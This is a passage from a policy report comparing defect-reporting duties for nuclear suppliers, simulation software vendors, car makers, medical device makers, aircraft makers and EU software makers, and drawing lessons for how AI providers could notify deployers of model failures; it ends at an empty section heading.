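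NEI 14-09 covers many topics. The NRC's *Guidance on Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21 Requirements* lists sections on when discovery happens, how buyers and suppliers should communicate during an evaluation, and how one company can transfer its duties to another, along with a flowchart and a checklist. The guide's only revision so far, which the agency announced in NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2024), clarifies what counts as a counterfeit part and otherwise makes editorial changes, and nobody commented on the draft.

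It is unclear whether NEI 14-09 repairs the damage done in 1991. In slides for an NRC workshop, *Industry Guidance on Part 21 Evaluation and Reporting* (2016), NEI still held that an event evaluation and report satisfy Part 21. It asked plants to state in the event report that Part 21 applies and to include as much of the Part 21 information as possible. That would help with cases like the 24 that NRC staff found, where the event report did not mention Part 21. The slides do not discuss defects that produce no event report.

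The NRC has officially met all five recommendations, but in substance it never carried out the first and most important one, which was to make its rule match the statute. The NRC Office of the Inspector General agreed to accept guidance in place of a revised rule and closed the last three recommendations in April 2018 (*Status of Recommendations*, 2018). That guidance is a voluntary manual written by the industry the NRC regulates.

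### A counterfeit pump shaft

The 2022 inquiry dealt mainly with counterfeit parts, but two of its cases show the effects the 1991 change could have. Both came from an unnamed NRC official.

At one plant, the shaft of an emergency water pump snapped soon after entering service. The operator investigated and confirmed that the shaft was counterfeit. It did not report this to the NRC because its compliance manager believed that Part 21 no longer applied once a part was in service. An official took the matter to the agency's specialists, who told him that a plant owed no Part 21 report if it had evaluated the failure under the event-reporting rules, even if those rules did not require a report either. This failure would have counted as an event only if both pumps had broken.

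At the other plant, about 15 steam leak detectors began failing unusually often. There was evidence that some had been repaired with defective parts. The operator checked whether the event rules required it to report the failures, found that they did not, and did not check the failures under Part 21.

The investigators also found a gap before a plant accepts a part. The NRC interprets Part 21 as applying only after acceptance, so a plant that catches a fake at delivery may never evaluate it. If the rule also stopped applying at installation, as the compliance manager believed, it would cover only spares in the storeroom, which is the scope the guide of 2000 gave it.

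These cases are not a fair test of the 2018 guidance. The inquiry does not date them, but the specialists told the official that a revision of Part 21 was under way, so that conversation took place before 2016. However, when the official told investigators that Part 21 "no longer does what was originally intended", he was describing the rule at the time of the inquiry.

The investigators' other evidence is suggestive but limited. The number of reports from operating plants had fallen by at least half since 2011. A source at one operator thought the company received parts worth screening under Part 21 two or three times a year, but the investigators found no Part 21 report from the company in the NRC's files. They did not substantiate the allegation that the NRC had lowered its standards for counterfeit parts.

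### Reports since 2024

The NRC publishes a running list, NRC's *Part 21 Reports*, in which each new case gets a number and each follow-up gets a suffix. The numbers run to 37 for 2024, 22 for 2025 and 9 for 2026 up to 10 June. The audit's chart counted reports from plants only, whereas this list also includes suppliers. Sorting the cases by who opened them gives a better comparison:

| Year | Cases opened by plant operators | Cases opened by suppliers | Total |
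|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 17 | 37 |
| 2025 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| 2026, to 10 June | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Plants reported 20 cases in 2024, close to the 22 reports of 1998 and far more than the three of 2009. The comparison is rough because the auditors do not explain how they counted follow-ups. Still, plants were clearly using Part 21 again by 2024, which is some evidence that the guidance, or the embarrassment of the 2022 inquiry, had an effect. The number of cases from plants then fell by more than half the following year.

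Some reports turn out to be false alarms. Companies retracted four of the 37 cases from 2024, three of them at the interim stage. The Browns Ferry plant in Alabama withdrew a report about a rupture disc after four weeks. Paragon, a supplier, filed four interim reports on a circuit breaker between April and June, then withdrew the case in July. A retraction rate of about one in nine seems acceptable in exchange for early warning, though readers of the notices have to follow later updates.

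RSCC Wire & Cable's notices would have been hard to keep up with. The company filed an interim report about a non-compliant insulated conductor on 25 July 2024 and a final report on 23 August, then retracted the final report on 6 September. It went on to update the retraction, and by 5 June 2026 it had sent 20 follow-ups, about one a month. Their titles have not mentioned a retraction since July 2025, so someone scanning the titles could not tell whether RSCC now considers the conductor defective.

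Evaluations can also take a long time. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs several plants, sent an interim report about a valve in June 2024 and its final evaluation in May 2026.

The list does not record whether anyone else acted on a report. It is surprisingly hard to find a documented case in which one plant's report led another plant to inspect or replace its own parts. In the closest cases, a plant's report got the manufacturer involved. Columbia Generating Station reported a problem with the O-rings in some valves in November 2024 and identified a defect the following June. The valves' maker, Valcor, filed its own report in August 2025, citing Columbia's. Duke Energy reported a circuit board in a battery charger in October 2024 and again in January 2025, and the manufacturer, Ametek, filed a final report in February.

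The manufacturer, Valcor, knew who else had bought the part, but its report came nine months after Columbia's first. Another plant with the same valves would have had to spot Columbia's entry on the NRC's website to learn of the problem sooner.

### What nobody has counted

Nobody has measured how many accidents Part 21 has prevented. That would require working out which of the reported parts would have failed, when, and whether backup equipment would have prevented an accident. The total number of defects is also unknown, so nobody can calculate what share of them plants and suppliers report. The number of reports could fall because parts are better, because there are fewer reactors, or because plants and suppliers are reporting a smaller share of defects.

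The 2011 auditors could show that plants were under-reporting defects because they could compare the plants' defect notices with a second set of records, the event reports. A regulator that receives only providers' defect notices would need independent records to make the same check, such as the fault logs kept by deployers like Larkfield.

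## Software companies under the nuclear rule

Part 21 covers some software as well as relays and pumps. Nuclear engineers use commercial simulation programs to check whether a pipe will survive an earthquake, or whether emergency equipment will keep its power supply. An error in such a program can make an unsafe plant design look safe. Car makers and aerospace firms buy many of the same programs, and the companies that write them rarely know what any one customer has calculated. Of all the suppliers under Part 21, these companies most resemble AI providers.

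### Errors that look like answers

Ansys, a simulation software company, sorts software errors into three classes, according to its *Reply to Nuclear Regulatory Commission September 7, 2023, Notice of Violations* (2023). A Class 1 error crashes the program. A Class 2 error produces visibly wrong output, such as a faulty graph. A Class 3 error lets the program finish and "yield results that may be wrong but are not easily identifiable as incorrect". Ansys writes a report on each Class 3 error and sends it to customers who pay for the service.

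Boeing's *Part 21 Report* (1996) reproduces three of these reports from January 1996. Report 96-02 concerns heat calculations for materials that conduct heat differently in different directions. If the conductivity in the z direction changed between steps of the calculation while the other two stayed the same, every result after the first step was wrong. The report lists revision 5.0 as the first faulty version and 5.3 as the corrected one, and suggests slightly changing the x conductivity as well as a workaround. An engineer could tell from this which old calculations to pull from the files.

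Ansys numbered the reports in sequence. In its covering letter, it told customers they should have received numbers 95-01 to 95-63 during 1995, along with nine revised reports, and asked them to get in touch if any were missing. Numbering is a simple way to let customers notice that a warning is missing. By 19 December 2022, the numbers for that year had reached at least 108, or about two reports a week.

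### Former customers Boeing could not find

Boeing had the reports because it had evidently once supplied nuclear firms with other companies' software. It still received error notices from its "former software suppliers" and passed them on to its own former customers and the NRC. It wrote to the NRC eight days after the date on Ansys's letter.

Five former customers received no notice because Boeing no longer had current addresses for them. They included Reactor Controls, Tenera Engineering Services and a Japanese nuclear analysis company. Any of them might still have been relying on a faulty calculation.

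Like an inference host, Boeing stood between the software's maker and the firms that used it. Ansys may never have known those five firms existed. Boeing knew their names but lacked up-to-date addresses, so keeping a list of purchasers, as Part 21 requires, would not have solved the problem.

### Error notices as a paid extra

Ansys now makes the customer responsible for that. Under the August edition of Ansys' *Quality Assurance Services Terms* (2024), a customer must tell Ansys whenever its contact details change. The terms describe an optional service, sold separately from the software licence, in two tiers. The cheaper-sounding one, the testing agreement, supplies test problems with expected answers so that customers can check their own installation. The service agreement adds the following:

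- a quality system that lets the customer buy the program as a "basic component" under Part 21;
- notice of any confirmed Class 3 error within five working days;
- Class 3 reports for 40 years after the service ends;
- one audit of Ansys's facilities, lasting up to two days.

In return, the customer must report any potential Class 3 error it discovers, and Ansys must investigate. Part 21 has no equivalent clause. If Larkfield had signed something similar, it would have had to tell the provider why it was splitting long messages into shorter ones.

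The 40 years make sense because people can still be relying on a calculation after the licence for the program that produced it has ended. For example, a pipe support that an engineer sized in 1995 may still be in use.

The "basic component" clause is recent. The February edition of Ansys' *Quality Assurance Services Terms* (2024) already promised the 40 years of reports but did not mention buying the software as a basic component. Without the clause, a plant would normally have to buy the program as a commercial grade item and dedicate it. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) publishes guidance on how to do this for design and analysis programs. Two plants can therefore receive the same code with different legal duties attached, depending on whether each bought the extra service.

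CSI, which makes structural analysis software, sells a more limited version. According to CSI's *Nuclear Compliance*, customers of its "enhanced error notification service" receive a notice whenever the company finds a qualifying error. The notice describes the error's nature, scope and impact and, where possible, includes a workaround. The customer decides whether the error is safety-related. CSI does not report errors to the NRC or any other agency, so the NRC learns of an error only if a customer evaluates and reports it.

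Bentley Systems, which makes the AutoPIPE program for analysing stress in pipes, also sells error reporting as a subscription. It posts detailed monthly reports to a private online community, but it also publishes a news feed about major and critical AutoPIPE errors. Ansys similarly puts its Class 3 reports on a web portal, where customers who have not bought the service have to look for them.

Selling notices works tolerably well when the buyers are nuclear plants, which know they need them because a regulator checks. Larkfield might not realise it should pay for warnings until it had missed one. Audits and certificates cost money for each customer, but sending an existing error report to one more customer costs almost nothing. A law could require AI providers to send notices free and let them charge for audits and certificates.

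### The inspection of Ansys

NRC inspectors visited Ansys from 26 to 30 June 2023. The *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Ansys Corporation No. 99902113/2023-201* (2023), issued that September, cites two violations of Part 21. The agency rated both at Severity Level IV, the lowest of four.

The first violation concerned which errors Ansys reported to customers. In its written procedure, Ansys said it was "in no position to determine how or if its software products were used" in safety-related work, so it left all evaluation to customers. But it told them only about Class 3 errors, and some Class 1 and Class 2 errors would also count as deviations. The NRC objected that nobody was evaluating the errors Ansys did not report. It had no objection to customers doing the evaluation.

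The second violation was that Ansys sent four error reports late, between 21 and 65 days after classifying the errors as Class 3. A supplier that leaves the evaluation to its purchasers has only five working days to tell them. Ansys's procedure allowed 60 days to prepare a report, apparently because Part 21 gives suppliers 60 days to finish an evaluation. The inspectors held that Ansys could not use the longer period because it always left the evaluation to its customers.

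This is probably the most useful ruling in the case for an AI provider. A provider that says in advance that it cannot judge its customers' uses has no reason to delay a warning for two months to evaluate those uses.

The inspectors also found that Ansys's quality system fell short of what two customers' purchase orders required, and they could not trace those requirements through to the code. Ansys treated the finished user's manual as the specification for how a program should operate. Because a deviation means a departure from a specification, Ansys could remove a deviation by changing the manual instead of fixing the program. In one notice from the 1996 batch, Ansys told customers that a command gave incorrect results for certain symmetrical structures. It planned to change the manual to clarify the limitation.

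Open-source components were another weak point. Ansys's own auditors had found third-party software in a product with no evidence that anyone had approved or tested it. The company revised its procedure and introduced a template and training, but did not check the versions already on sale for the same problem.

### Who can judge the hazard

In its October 2023 reply, Ansys said that only customers can determine whether an error is a defect. Its software is a commercial grade product that simulates whatever the customer enters, and Ansys has no access to the plant's designs or materials. It promised to tell the NRC if it ever learned of a defect that a customer had not reported.

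That is a fair description of what Ansys can see, but its defence of the three classes is less convincing. It argued that Class 1 and Class 2 errors cannot create a substantial safety hazard, because users will notice them and cannot rely on the program until someone corrects them. This is persuasive for a crash, but for a wrong graph it assumes that an error obvious to Ansys's staff will be obvious to every user. Ansys added that staff can move an error up to Class 3, and that reporting too many errors could obscure the ones that matter. The second point is somewhat persuasive at two reports a week.

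The company also wrote that no customer had ever told it of a defect caused by its software. This is weak evidence that there were none, because Part 21 does not require a customer that evaluates an error to send Ansys the result.

Ansys agreed to report deviations within five days of verifying them, which meant ruling out causes such as a user's mistake. Screening out false alarms is sensible, but Ansys's reply sets no limit on how long verification may take. An AI provider that made the same promise could keep a failure mode "under verification" for months.

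Bentley conceded the point that Ansys defended. After the NRC cited it for a similar violation in 2024, Bentley agreed to delete a statement that it was "unable to determine whether there is an actual safety hazard" resulting from a software error. According to Bentley Systems' *Response to Vendor Inspection Report* (2024), the company's staff assess how each error could affect users' models. Bentley notifies subscribers of errors rated "critical" within five days of discovery, and the notice now includes a summary of that assessment. Customers still decide whether their own plants are at risk.

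This seems a better division of labour for AI. Larkfield's provider cannot know how a clinic handles urgent messages, but it can test how often the model misses a symptom in a long message and put the rate in the notice.

Bentley's system still depends on rating each error correctly. If Bentley rates a critical error too low, its customers do not get the five-day warning. Bentley had to open a review of errors it may have misrated, including two that came up during the inspection. One of these was in how the software distributed a plate's own weight. According to the NRC's *Bentley Systems' Response to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report* (2024), the agency had no further questions about Bentley's reply but reserved the right to check the changes at a later inspection.

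### ETAP and AutoPIPE

On 26 June 2024, Operation Technology, Inc. (OTI) emailed nuclear operators about an error in ETAP, its program for analysing electrical systems. The error affected the part that calculates whether a power system stays stable after a sudden disturbance. OTI did not know which plants had used that part, or how, so it asked the operators to evaluate the error themselves.

One recipient was Southern Nuclear, which runs the Hatch and Vogtle plants in Georgia. It had to re-examine its calculations of bus transfers, in which a plant switches equipment from one power supply to another. In its *Interim 10 CFR 21.21(a)(2) Report* (2024), Southern Nuclear told the NRC on 9 September that it could not finish within 60 days, partly because of staff availability. That was 75 days after OTI's email but 61 days after OTI revised its error report, so Southern Nuclear may have counted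 from the revision.

Southern Nuclear concluded on 26 March 2025, nine months after the email, that the error could have created a substantial safety hazard if left uncorrected, by degrading essential safety equipment. However, none of the calculations for Hatch or for Vogtle's first two units had given a falsely favourable result, according to NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 28, 2025* (2025).

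Documented cases of one plant's report prompting checks at another are rare, but here a supplier's warning clearly led a customer to recheck its work. OTI also emailed other operators, and the NRC's list up to June 2026 includes no ETAP reports from them. They may not have used the affected feature, or they may have found no hazard. Part 21 would not require a report in either case, so the list doesn't indicate whether they checked.

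The NRC inspected OTI in August 2025 and reviewed the ETAP error report among others. OTI had handed the evaluation to its customers, just as Ansys did, but the inspectors found no Part 21 violation. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report of Operation Technology, Incorporated No. 99901350/2025-201* (2025) records one minor finding, that OTI's procedure did not define a deviation or the point of discovery. The inspectors did not cite OTI for this because there was ample evidence that it followed the rule in practice. They did cite OTI over its programme for correcting quality problems, which falls under a separate requirement. The NRC had inspected the company only once before, in 2003.

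Less information is public about the AutoPIPE case. Xcel Energy's Prairie Island plant in Minnesota filed an interim report about the software on 9 February 2024, updated it in April and closed it on 3 October. The NRC's list does not describe the error, name who found it or give the reason for closing the case. Another AutoPIPE user would learn from it only that something might have been wrong with the program.

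### What an AI provider could copy

The Ansys report on heat calculations would translate quite well into a notice for Larkfield. The right-hand column is invented.

| Item | Ansys report 96-02 | Notice from Larkfield's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Conductivity changes in the z direction only | A symptom follows a long list of repeat prescriptions |
| Effect | Results are wrong after the first step | The model misses the symptom in some messages |
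| First faulty version | Revision 5.0 | The earliest snapshot in which testers found the problem |
| Correction | Revision 5.3 | A later snapshot that misses fewer symptoms |
| Workaround | Change the x conductivity slightly too | Split long messages before sending them |

The Ansys error affected every calculation that met the stated condition, and revision 5.3 removed it, so an engineer only had to list the affected calculations and run them again. Larkfield's model misjudged only some messages. Larkfield can test a sample of old messages to estimate how many, but the model may answer the same message differently on a second attempt. The correction may also only reduce the problem, or make something else worse.

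Nuclear customers also benefited from software versions that did not change. An Ansys customer that stays on revision 5.0 keeps the same known error until it chooses to upgrade. But a provider that hosts its own model can withdraw a snapshot, and Larkfield then cannot rerun last year's messages on the model that sorted them.

AI providers would need a different threshold from Ansys's. Class 3, which covers errors that customers cannot easily spot, is a useful category for simulation software because many errors there are obvious. Most of a language model's mistakes look plausible and produce no error message, as when a model overlooks chest pain in a ranking. A provider that had to report every Class 3 error would have to report almost everything except outages and garbled text.

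How long a provider should keep sending notices depends on how long the model's output stays in use. Larkfield would mainly want to know about patients whose messages the tool had misjudged in recent weeks, so it would not need 40 years of notices. A company that had used the same model to write its payroll software might want warnings for as long as that software ran.

Both arrangements also assume that the customer can act on the warning. Southern Nuclear had engineers, stored calculations and a regulator expecting an answer, and it still needed nine months. A small company like Larkfield may have only one person who understands the model, which is a good reason to require the provider to include its own test results and a workaround in the warning.

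## What defect reporting has achieved in cars, medical devices and aircraft

The United States required aircraft and car makers to report defects several years before it required nuclear suppliers to, and medical device makers now file more than a million reports a year. These industries provide more evidence about late reporting than the few dozen nuclear cases a year, and some evidence suggests that acting on defects in cars prevents accidents. Companies that sell software in the EU have had a similar duty since September 2026.

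### Car makers and their suppliers

A car maker must report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that it is related to safety. The rule, Part 573 of Title 49 (NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*), lets a manufacturer first send its name, the vehicles affected and a description of the defect, and add the rest as it becomes available. The truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days in March 1971, according to *FMVSR Interpretation* (Carter, 1971), but the limit is still five.

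The manufacturer must also write to owners, normally within 60 days of its report, under a companion rule called Part 577. Federal law requires it to fix the defect free of charge. Manufacturers can find owners because states register cars, but nobody keeps a similar register of who has built what on which AI model.

In a 1971 letter, NHTSA also addressed what happens when a supplier leaves the reporting to someone else. If a maker of concrete mixers learned of faulty brakes and told the truck's manufacturer, which promised to report them but didn't, both companies would be in violation until one of them filed. Part 573 now goes further when a faulty component is in several manufacturers' vehicles, requiring the component's maker and each vehicle manufacturer to report. Under a similar AI rule, a provider could not meet its duty by telling an inference host and trusting it to warn Larkfield.

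*Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?* (Bae and Benítez-Silva, 2011) provides some of the only direct evidence on safety. It estimates that a 10% rise in a car model's recall rate was associated with roughly 1% fewer accidents involving that model. The estimate is observational and covers the combined effect of the report, letter and free repair. A deployer that received only the letter might benefit much less.

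### The GM ignition switch

General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A bump or a heavy key ring could knock it out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and the power steering and stopped the airbags from inflating.

GM had received complaints about cars stalling by 2005. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that GM's engineers had treated the stalling as a customer convenience issue, partly because they did not realise that the airbags stopped working when the engine cut out. In December 2005, GM sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that customers take heavy items off their key rings, but it did not recall the cars for another eight years.

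The classification mattered because Part 573 requires a report only for defects related to safety. GM's recall committee made its decision on Friday 31 January 2014, and the company reported to NHTSA five working days later, on Friday 7 February, which was on time if counted from that decision. NHTSA holds that the deadline runs from when a manufacturer knew or should have known of the defect, whatever its committees have decided. In May 2014, GM admitted reporting late and paid a civil penalty of $35 million, the maximum at the time. In a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted that it had kept the defect from NHTSA starting in about the spring of 2012, and it forfeited $900 million. The recall had by then grown to about 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

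In April 2006, the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stiffer version but kept the old part number, which is uncomfortably close to a silent update. GM's investigators later struggled to explain why the crashes seemed to stop with the 2008 models. An engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt found the explanation by taking apart an old switch and a new one and seeing that they differed.

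NHTSA had clues as well. Its *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) requires car makers to send the agency early warning data such as injury claims, complaints and warranty claims, whether or not they think they have a defect. A similar second record let the nuclear auditors catch unreported defects. But NHTSA considered investigating the Cobalt's airbags in 2007 and 2010 and decided against it both times. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2015 that NHTSA staff had overlooked a state trooper's report in the agency's files that linked the switch to the airbags.

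### Late reports on medical devices

Under Part 803 of Title 21, makers of medical devices must report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. The limit drops to five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Both deadlines run from when the company learns of the event, so it cannot gain time by delaying a decision about what the event means.

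Companies still miss the reporting deadline. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report. The study covered reports from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022.

| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
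|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The BMJ Group press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the number of reports that missed the deadline as over 1.2 million, but this includes undated reports, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, or 16% of those with usable dates, and 1,004 of these were reports of deaths. Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months, so a slightly longer deadline would have made little difference. Reports were late most often for the riskiest class of device, at 22.4% of dated reports, compared with 6.9% for the least risky class.

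Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). The medical technology company BD was among those with the most late reports, and its spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the reports related to observations from an inspection in March 2020. If the inspection prompted BD to file old reports, some of the lateness the study measured came from a company catching up. The figures do not include companies that never filed.

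Everhart and colleagues could not tell why reports were late or whether the delays hurt anyone. They could measure lateness only because the form has a field for the date the company found out, and the FDA publishes that date. An AI rule could easily copy that field. Outsiders could then check a provider's punctuality without access to its internal files, although the provider could misstate the date.

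Manufacturers also depend on hearing from users. Part 803 requires hospitals to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled studies of health professionals and found that about 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The studies varied enormously, so these averages are rough, but they suggest that a provider waiting for complaints from clinics would hear about only some of the failures.

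Of the 5.1 million adverse event reports the FDA received between 2015 and 2019, only 215 concerned product codes for software that is itself a medical device, according to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*. The count leaves out software inside other devices, and there were far fewer software products than pumps and implants. But software failures can also be harder to notice than a pump that stops working. If Larkfield's tool puts a message in the wrong pile, the clinic may never learn that the software contributed to a late diagnosis.

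### Corrections, and who hears of them

Under a separate rule, Part 806, a company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within ten working days of starting. Part 806 does not require the company to notify users, but the FDA, in its recall policy, expects companies to notify their customers promptly. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel* describes the equivalent used in many countries, the field safety notice, in which a manufacturer explains the risk and recommends what users should do.

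The manufacturer of a physical device usually has to contact the user anyway, because it needs to collect the pump or send a technician. The provider of a hosted model can correct a fault on its own servers without contacting anyone. Larkfield would then have no reason to recheck the messages that the faulty version had already sorted, which are the remaining danger. A duty that relied on corrections to reveal problems would work much less well for AI than for pumps.

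### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device must normally seek the FDA's authorisation again, which is a poor fit for software that its makers retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve *predetermined change control plans*, in which a manufacturer describes certain future changes when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

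In guidance for AI-enabled devices finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks that a plan include a description of the specific changes the company intends to make, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The protocol sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks for each change, and how the company will roll it out and inform users. The approval does not cover a change that fails its tests or is not in the plan.

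Suppose Larkfield's tool counted as a medical device and Larkfield wanted to move to newer snapshots of the provider's model. In its plan, Larkfield might promise to test each new snapshot on 2,000 messages that doctors have already sorted, and to switch only if the snapshot misses no more urgent messages than the current one. The regulator would get a real commitment, and Larkfield wouldn't have to file an application for every upgrade.

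It would work only if Larkfield controlled when it switched to a new model version. If the provider pointed an alias at a new snapshot overnight, Larkfield would be running a version it had never tested, in breach of its own plan and possibly without knowing it. Approving changes in advance therefore makes notice from the provider more important.

The plans also deal with intended changes, not undiscovered failure modes. Congress anticipated part of this problem by allowing the FDA to require notification if a device does not function as intended under its plan. But a plan would not prompt anyone to look for the trouble with long messages unless its tests happened to include such messages.

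### Aircraft and the 737 MAX alert

Aircraft makers have the shortest deadline of the older regimes. Under section 21.3 of Title 14, as reprinted by the Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA, 2023), a company must report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of determining that a reportable failure, malfunction or defect has occurred. The section covers defects that have caused any of the occurrences it lists, such as fires and engine failures. If a product has left the factory's quality system, the company must also report defects that it determines could cause one of these occurrences.

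The section does not require the manufacturer to tell airlines. When the FAA adopted the rule around 1970, some commenters evidently preferred to rely on manufacturers' existing contacts with their customers. The FAA replied that it had "no desire to alter" those relationships but did not accept them as a substitute for a rule. Airlines mostly learn of problems through manufacturers' bulletins and, when the FAA orders a fix, through airworthiness directives.

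Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a short reporting deadline can be ineffective. The aircraft has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing meant every MAX to have an alert that lit up when the two sensors' readings differed, and it told pilots this in its manuals. But because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display.

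| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2017 | Boeing delivers the first 737 MAX |
| Later in 2017 | Boeing's engineers find the fault. The company judges that it does not affect safety and plans to fix it in a later software update, which it eventually schedules for 2020 |
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggers an automatic system that pushes the nose down. All 189 people on board die |
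| 6 November 2018 | Boeing sends airlines a bulletin that describes the alert as available only with the optional display |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes after a similar sequence of events, killing 157 people |
| 5 May 2019 | Boeing publicly explains that it had known of the fault since 2017 |

The airlines and the FAA therefore went about a year without information that Boeing had. Boeing had once reported errors in another company's software much faster, passing Ansys's error reports to its former nuclear customers within about a week.

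How much the missing alert mattered is debatable. The FAA considered the fault low risk but said earlier communication with airlines would have helped avoid confusion. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. The aircraft had flown with the same bad sensor the day before, and without the alert, that crew could not record the disagreement in the log for the mechanics to find. Boeing saw the alert as extra information for pilots, but it would also have given the maintenance crew a clue. This is a good argument for telling users about faults that look minor to the manufacturer.

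The 24-hour limit did not help because it starts when the manufacturer determines that it has something to report, and Boeing had determined that it did not. As at GM, an internal judgement about safety kept the deadline from applying. If Larkfield's provider had to give notice only of failures that it had itself classed as dangerous, it could class the problem with long messages as a quality issue and wait for the next release.

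### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents affecting a product's security and any "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning a weakness that reliable evidence shows an attacker has already used. The Act mostly excludes stand-alone online services, so a provider that only sells access to a model through an API may have no obligations under it.

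The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available or, for an incident, a month after the fuller notification. Manufacturers file all reports through one website run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Each report goes to ENISA and one national response team, which passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale.

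Reporting in stages is a sensible answer to International Harvester's 1971 complaint that a company cannot know everything in five days. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the first stage requires little more than the manufacturer, the product, a title, the type of event and, if known, the countries where the product is available. Within 72 hours, the manufacturer must also state which protective measures users can take.

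Article 14 also requires a manufacturer to inform affected users, and all users where appropriate, of the vulnerability or incident and of anything they can do to protect themselves. If the manufacturer does not do so in good time, the national response team may inform them itself. Part 21 has no such provision. But the Act sets no deadline in hours for notifying users, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *CRA reporting obligations*, advises that manufacturers should inform users according to risk and need not disclose the matter publicly.

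From December 2027, the Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. Under such a rule, Larkfield could not start splitting long messages without telling the provider.

The Act's reporting trigger is narrow, though. A vulnerability that nobody has exploited need not be reported, however dangerous it is, and the voluntary channel for such reports is not yet open. When a model overlooks a symptom, there is no attacker and no data leak, so copying the Act's definitions would leave out the failures that matter most to Larkfield.

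There is little experience with the Cyber Resilience Act so far. Only three in ten German companies were prepared just before the deadline, according to *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a release from Bitkom, the German digital industry association. iThome's *歐盟網路韌性法案9月啟動漏洞與資安事件通報義務* (2026) reports that 66% of the 843 people in software and open source whom the Linux Foundation surveyed early in 2026 were unfamiliar with the Act. Among the manufacturers, 32% had a list of software components for all their products. A company without such a list may not notice when a warning about a component affects its products.

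The website opened on time but was basic. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, notes that companies must type each notification into a web form because their own systems cannot yet submit it automatically. If they pick the wrong country's response team, they may have to start again.

National supervision is lagging in at least one large member state. Germany plans to give its cybersecurity agency 141 posts to oversee the Act, but the law to do so was still a draft seven weeks after reporting began (Seyfferth, 2026, *Cyberresilienz-Gesetz*). *Cyber Resilience Act* (heise online, 2026) reports that by 1 December the German government's first assessment was that the reporting process was working, but with gaps in testing bodies and capacity. The government was assessing its own system after less than three months. ENISA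 has until September 2028 to publish its first report on trends, and until then outsiders may have little idea how many reports arrive late.

### Which duties reach the user

All of these regimes send information to an authority, but they differ much more in what they require for the product's users.

| Duty | Deadline for telling the authority | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|
| Cars (Parts 573 and 577) | 5 working days after determining that a defect is related to safety | Letter to owners, normally within 60 days of the report |
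| Device events (Part 803) | 30 days after learning of the event, or 5 working days if urgent | None required |
| Device corrections (Part 806) | 10 working days after starting the correction | Expected under the FDA's recall policy |
| Aircraft (section 21.3) | 24 hours after determining that a reportable event has occurred | None required |
| Software (Cyber Resilience Act) | 24 hours after becoming aware, then 72 hours | Required, with no fixed number of hours |

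Of the three industries, cars have the strongest notice to users, backed by a deadline and a free repair, and they are also where a study has found a measurable drop in accidents. One study of one industry cannot establish that the notice caused the drop, but the result fits the ordinary expectation that a warning works best when it reaches someone who can act on it.

The length of a reporting deadline seems to have mattered less than the event that starts it. GM and Boeing had days to report, but GM took years and Boeing took months because each had decided that the fault was not a safety matter. Medical device makers cannot avoid the deadline by making that decision, and most of their reports that included dates arrived on time.

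The companies' own procedures also failed to bring the worst delays to light. An engineer working for a bereaved family found the altered GM switch, a crash led Boeing to explain its alert, and academics used a public database to count late device reports. Outsiders could expose similar delays in AI only if they had something comparable to a switch they could take apart or a date they could check.

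## What deployers were told when AI models changed or failed

AI has no equivalent of the NRC's running list of defect reports. Anyone who wants to know what customers were told, and when, has to piece it together from status pages, engineering blogs and apologies, most of which the providers wrote themselves. Seven reasonably well-dated cases since April 2025 suggest that providers usually disclosed a problem within days of identifying it, but sometimes took weeks to identify it.

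### Consumer chatbots

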